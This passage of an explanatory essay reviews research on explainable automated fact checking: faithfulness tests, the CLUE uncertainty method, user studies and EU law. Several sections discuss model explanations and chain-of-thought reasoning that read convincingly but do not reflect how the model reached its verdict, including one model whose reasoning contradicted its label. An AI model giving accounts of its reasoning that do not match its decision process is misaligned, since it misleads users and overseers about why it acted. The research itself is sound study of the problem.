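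Even in this setting, nothing ensures that the selected sentences are the ones behind the verdict. The part of the model that predicts the verdict has access to the whole report. The part that selects sentences learns to match the journalist's summary, and that target stays the same even when the predicted verdict is wrong. If the model called the oil-spill claim "true", the sentences about 1970 would still be the right selection by this standard, but they would contradict the model's verdict. The model's macro F1 is 32, so this must happen often.

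The thesis does not address this gap. It introduces written explanations as text that explains how the model reached its prediction, and then says that the summaries "represent justifications for the fact-check and thus an explanation" for the label. But a summary can justify the fact-check without explaining how the model reached the label. One could test the connection by deleting the selected sentences from the report and checking whether the verdict changes more than when one deletes others. Atanasova and colleagues report no such test. They did find that a verdict model trained only on the program's chosen sentences scored 30.0, against 31.3 with the full report, so those sentences contain most of the information that a model can use, but the joint model may not have used them.

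The later paper *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) edits sentences selected in this way to make them more fluent and readable. This editing can make a justification more plausible but not more faithful.

A justification is still useful even if it isn't faithful. A journalist can check the claim about the 1970 spills against the sources and reach a verdict without knowing anything about the model. But the journalist can't use the justification to decide whether to trust the system on the next claim.

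### Whether faithfulness can be measured

The masking test's results can't be checked against a correct answer, because no one has an independent record of which words a network relied on. A text with a third of its words masked looks unlike most of what the network saw in training, so F1 may fall because the text is strange and not because the missing words mattered. Conversely, models can remain confident when only a few words are left that look like nonsense to people, as Shi Feng and others found in 2018 work cited in the diagnostic study. Atanasova and colleagues therefore treat masking as an approximation and designed the study's other tests partly to supplement it.

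The consistency tests measure the network's internal activity but average it over layers and units, so two quite different computations could produce similar averages. Every method also had only low to moderate consistency scores across instances, and it is hard to tell whether the highlights or the averages caused this.

Researchers have since used some of these tests for training as well as evaluation. In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova added faithfulness, consistency across instances and confidence indication to the training objectives of a model that learns to explain its predictions. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* notes that this work used FEVER, where the explanation consists of sentences from Wikipedia rather than from a journalist's finished report. Part of the objection to the PolitiFact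 study therefore doesn't apply to it. But a good score on a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness once a model has been trained to do well on it, so an independent measure becomes more important.

Sun's PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which Augenstein and Atanasova supervised, takes up the problem of measurement. One chapter presents a framework, published with both supervisors in 2025, for comparing different kinds of highlights by the same tests. Ordinary highlights score single words. Other methods score pairs, either one word from the claim and one from the evidence, or two longer phrases. In an example from FEVER, "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and this match helps to support the claim. Scores for pairs can show the match, which scores for single words cannot, and they come closer to the rationales that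 Augenstein said fact checking would need.

The problem is harder for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before its answer. These steps can read like a full account of how the model reached its verdict, but Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process and could give users unjustified confidence in the verdict. In a 2026 paper included in the thesis, Sun and others test the measures of faithfulness, comparing "contextual" with "parametric" ones. Roughly, contextual measures test whether the answer changes when the text the model works from is changed, while parametric measures involve changing the model's internal parameters. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Sun concludes more generally that no single form of explanation or measure is sufficient for all tasks.

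Current tests are therefore better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. If masking the highlighted words hurts the model's performance no more than masking random ones, the highlights have failed the test, even if the correct explanation is unknown. Written reasoning can also fail visibly by contradicting the label, as when the model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested wrote that the Labor Day claim was refuted and then labelled it "supported". Even when the reasoning and the label agree, the model may have reached the label in some other way.

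## The questions the thesis left open and the answers so far

At the end of the summary chapter, Augenstein listed what explainable fact checking still needed: large datasets with explanations, methods that combine what researchers had studied separately, and studies of whether explanations help people make decisions. She also predicted that new European law would soon lead online platforms to look for explainable fact-checking software.

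### Datasets with explanations

Augenstein put datasets first because new ones had repeatedly led to new research. Work on complete veracity prediction, for instance, became popular only in 2018, when FEVER appeared. The PolitiFact data for the experiment on written explanations had only about 10,000 training examples, which made even simple methods hard to beat.

Several datasets now pair real claims with explanations that people wrote. *REFLEX* (2025), which presents a method for generating explanations, uses three of them: RAW-FC, LIAR-RAW and AVeriTeC. *From Fragments to Facts* (2025) draws on fact-checks in Hindi. These explanations are journalists' justifications for their verdicts, so researchers can use them to train a model to argue like a journalist, but not to check whether a model's explanation is faithful to how the model reached its verdict. Their style can also depend on the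 verdict. In the Hindi data, explanations of true news mostly just give information, while those of fake news are far more detailed and state the verdict explicitly. A model could learn to write in the expected style for whichever verdict it has chosen, even a wrong one.

*From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to marking the evidence itself. It uses the 49,718 hyperlinks in 13,106 PolitiFact articles as markers, since journalists tend to link where they state a fact from a source. A language model then rewrites each linked sentence so that it makes sense alone. For example, "He took office in 2019" becomes a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the presidency of Ukraine. Rewriting made the sentences easier to find by search, and giving the extracted evidence to a language model raised the macro F1 of its verdicts by 10 to 20 points.

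However, as in the experiment on written explanations, the sentences come from finished fact-checks, though Sahitaj and colleagues removed any that stated the verdict. A new claim has no finished fact-check unless it resembles a claim that has already been checked. A link also shows where a fact came from, but not how much it counted towards the verdict.

This collection is not much larger than the one Augenstein found too small. Size matters less now because a language model can write an explanation after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Researchers still lack data for testing whether such explanations are faithful, and human-written justifications can't provide it.

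### Joining the steps

Augenstein knew of no paper that trained a model both to find check-worthy claims and to carry out the later steps of fact checking. Researchers usually assumed that someone had already chosen the claim, and often that someone had found the evidence too.

Later evidence suggests that the steps stayed largely separate. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, cite a review in which only 31% of research articles on automating fact checking included a method for retrieving evidence. They also interviewed ten fact-checkers, who used a patchwork of tools that each did one job. Most were content with their tools for finding claims and had little interest in how these worked, because a bad suggestion does little harm at that stage. Joint training might still improve the tools, but these fact-checkers had more pressing problems.

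Augenstein also wanted more research on adapting models to changes in language over time. This was difficult because many datasets contain no dates. Researchers often discard dates even for tweets, where they are easy to obtain, and the tweets may be gone by the time someone needs the dates. Systems that search the web when they receive a claim can now find facts newer than their training data. But they still need the claim's date, since a statement about unemployment can be true one year and false the next.

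Her third proposal was to combine rationales, written explanations and explanations of the whole model. She was "certain" that studying them together would give users more stable and informative explanations. The proposal became part of ExplainYourself, a larger project funded by the European Research Council. Work began on 1 September 2023, according to Augenstein's research group (CopeNLU, 2023), and this type of grant lasts up to five years. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, highlighting the right rationale is a good first step but does not fully explain a prediction. A fact-checking model must relate the claim to several documents and to common knowledge, and no existing method explained that process. The project also aims to produce different explanations for users who need different information.

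### Explaining why a model is unsure

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method from the project that combines highlights with written text. Most systems report uncertainty as a number or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". CLUE is meant to show the user which agreements and conflicts in the evidence cause the uncertainty.

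It starts with a claim and two pieces of evidence. The model assigns a probability P to each of three labels: "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". CLUE measures uncertainty by entropy:

u = −Σ P · log P

The sum runs over the three labels. With natural logarithms, u is about 0.39 if their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and about 0.94 if they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second value is close to the maximum of 1.10, which u reaches when the three labels are equally likely.

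CLUE next searches for related phrases between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how strongly the processing of one word draws on another. CLUE takes the head in the last layer that matters most for the answer and uses its weights to measure how strongly words in the two texts are linked. An algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words within a group form a phrase. A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

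Finally, the first model receives the three pairs with the strongest links, along with instructions and three worked examples. It gives its verdict and explains how these pairs affect its confidence. In a second version, called steering, CLUE also adjusts 100 attention heads while the model writes. In these heads, it reduces the weight of each word outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth of its value, then rescales the weights.

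Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used CLUE on the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it. The model judged the claim false. One piece of evidence had a heading that denied a professor had said this. According to CLUE's explanation, the heading contradicts the claim and makes the model more certain. But the explanation also treats the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same heading as agreeing with the claim and making the model less certain. A reader can see that this is a mistake, because the heading denies that the professor said those words. It is harder to tell whether the model misread the heading when it reached its verdict or the error arose only in the explanation.

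To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and recorded how much the entropy changed. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word more often when the change is large. They calculated the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentioned the word, which can range from −1 to 1, for three language models on two datasets. Ordinary instructions to point out conflicting evidence gave negative correlations in all six cases, from −0.13 to −0.03. CLUE with steering gave positive correlations, from 0.02 to 0.10. This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations also mentioned at best 44% of the phrase pairs that the model had received and was supposed to report.

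The human evaluation is weaker than it looks. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims: one from ordinary instructions and one from each of CLUE's two versions. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE took first place between 67% and 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset. These figures combine both versions, so random ranking would give CLUE about 67%. CLUE reached 73% for helpfulness, but its 68% for overall quality is too close to chance to show a clear preference. The version without steering did slightly better on overall quality, although steering produced the more faithful explanations.

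CLUE covers only part of what Augenstein proposed. It does not explain the model as a whole, for example by identifying trigger words that mislead it. It also explains doubt only when it comes from conflicts in the supplied evidence. For a claim like the one about sharks and vaccines, the search never returned the relevant evidence, so CLUE has no phrases from that evidence to compare.

### What fact-checkers want explained

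Augenstein wrote in 2021 that real user studies might "seem far off", but she has since co-written two. For the first, Warren and colleagues spoke for about an hour each with fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024.

Several of the fact-checkers did not know how to interpret their tools' confidence scores. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The windmill verdict came with a certainty of 31%, which a user could easily read as the probability that the claim is false. But the 31% comes from entropy. The model was choosing between "true" and "false", so the label it preferred should have had a probability of at least 50%. Another fact-checker said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that it would be "amazing" if a tool gave a reason for its doubt, such as that a report's author has often had papers retracted.

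The interviewees wanted the explanation to follow the steps of their own work. One had used a tool that linked to a twenty-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not understand. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past twelve months and filtered them by certain keywords. Nine of the ten brought up replicability, meaning that a reader should be able to visit the same sources, repeat the steps and see why the evidence was convincing. A record of the steps would also help when evidence is missing, because a reader could see from the search terms if the search was poor.

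Only three of the ten interviewees raised faithfulness, while nine wanted to verify the output. This makes sense for people who intend to check the sources anyway. It also means that better explanations won't make up for unsuitable evidence. Fact-checkers look for court documents, official statistics and original recordings, whereas automated systems tend to use Wikipedia, news reports or existing fact-checks. Ten interviews in English can't show how common these views are, but the last two brought up no new themes.

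### Whether explanations help people decide

The second study, *Show me the evidence*, was an experiment with 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers. Each participant saw eight claims, and each claim came with a system's verdict, the system's certainty and two evidence documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

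A third of them also received CLUE explanations of the system's uncertainty, and another third received explanations that justified the verdict. The rest received only a sentence repeating the system's verdict and certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
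| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

Participants clearly distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones, about equally well in all three groups. Acceptance of both correct and wrong verdicts was three or four points higher with explanations of the verdict, as one would expect if the explanations persuaded people without informing them. But these differences are too small to rule out chance. The explanations therefore had no measurable effect on these decisions, although people rated them as more helpful than no explanation. They did lead people to open fewer documents.

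Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected participants from relying too much on the system. Participants' comments support this, and participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else. But everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the results can't show how people would have done without it. The researchers had also edited some explanations to make them more consistent, which might not be possible in a working system.

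Other experiments have found that explanations can both help and harm. *Show Me the Work* cites one in which highlights and similar past cases did not affect whether people believed a news story, but made them rely more on the system when it was wrong. In another, written explanations helped ordinary readers, but not journalists, identify false information.

An explanation might also teach people to check claims themselves. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 people. Some received a verdict with a summary of the evidence, and others explored the evidence with the system's guidance but received no verdict. Immediately afterwards, both groups were much more accurate than people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, without the system, they did no better than the news readers on claims they had not seen before. A group that had searched for evidence by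 themselves still had a large advantage, but the researchers added that group in a later phase, so comparisons with it are less secure than those among the other three. The result for guided exploration is more surprising than the result for verdicts, because withholding the verdict was supposed to make people do the reasoning themselves.

In the abstract of her thesis, Augenstein names two more ways of involving people, active learning and collective intelligence, but she does not develop them in the chapter on future work. In active learning, a system selects the examples that would improve it most, often those with its least certain predictions, for people to label. Warren and colleagues report that researchers have used this successfully to find claims. Collective intelligence means pooling the judgements of many people, and social media platforms have since adopted a form of it.

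### What European law requires

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020. Augenstein wrote that the European Union had passed it that month, but the European Parliament and the Council did not adopt it until 19 October 2022. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users its reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, or suspends their accounts, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. The reasons must include the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society, including to public debate and elections. Augenstein expected that larger providers would have to flag harmful content, but the Act contains no general duty to check facts or label false posts,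 and most false statements are not illegal. A platform that demotes a post as false must give its reasons, but it need not explain how a model computed the verdict.

Data protection law requires more explanation of how a system works, but for fewer decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision about them has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is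 a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

That is close to a legal demand for explanations that are both faithful and understandable. But a verdict on a public claim is usually not a decision about a person that has effects of this kind. It might become one if, for example, a platform automatically closed someone's account because of the verdict and the person lost their income.

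The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act contains its own right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, but fact-checking systems are not on the list. Article 50 affects fact checking more directly because it requires providers to add a machine-detectable mark to AI-generated text. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue that the exemption for tools that only assist with editing does not cover fact-checking systems, since these assign truth values. Readers could learn from such a mark that software wrote a text, but not why the software reached its verdict.

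### What the platforms did

Augenstein expected the Digital Services Act to make platforms look for explainable fact-checking methods, which would bring industry research and user studies. Some of the largest platforms instead moved away from professional fact-checking. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that fact-checkers used to find claims. In January 2025, it announced that it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in the United States, though not yet elsewhere. The same month, Google told the European Commission that it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube. European rules did not prevent this, because the commitments to work with fact-checkers were voluntary. Both user studies that Augenstein co-wrote came from universities.

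Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, modelled on the system at X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and a note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This is collective intelligence as the thesis's abstract uses the term. The notes are also explanations, since they give reasons and usually a source. In July 2025, X began a trial that lets software write notes too, while people still decide which ones appear. That comes nearest to what Augenstein predicted, but no law required it. The raters judge whether a note is helpful, so their ratings don't show whether it reflects how the software arrived at it.

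Half of American adults now use chatbots, according to figures that Churina and colleagues cite, and some use them to check whether something they have read is true. Many chatbots link to their sources. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on such links. In their own experiment, where the documents opened next to the verdict, 64% of participants opened every one.
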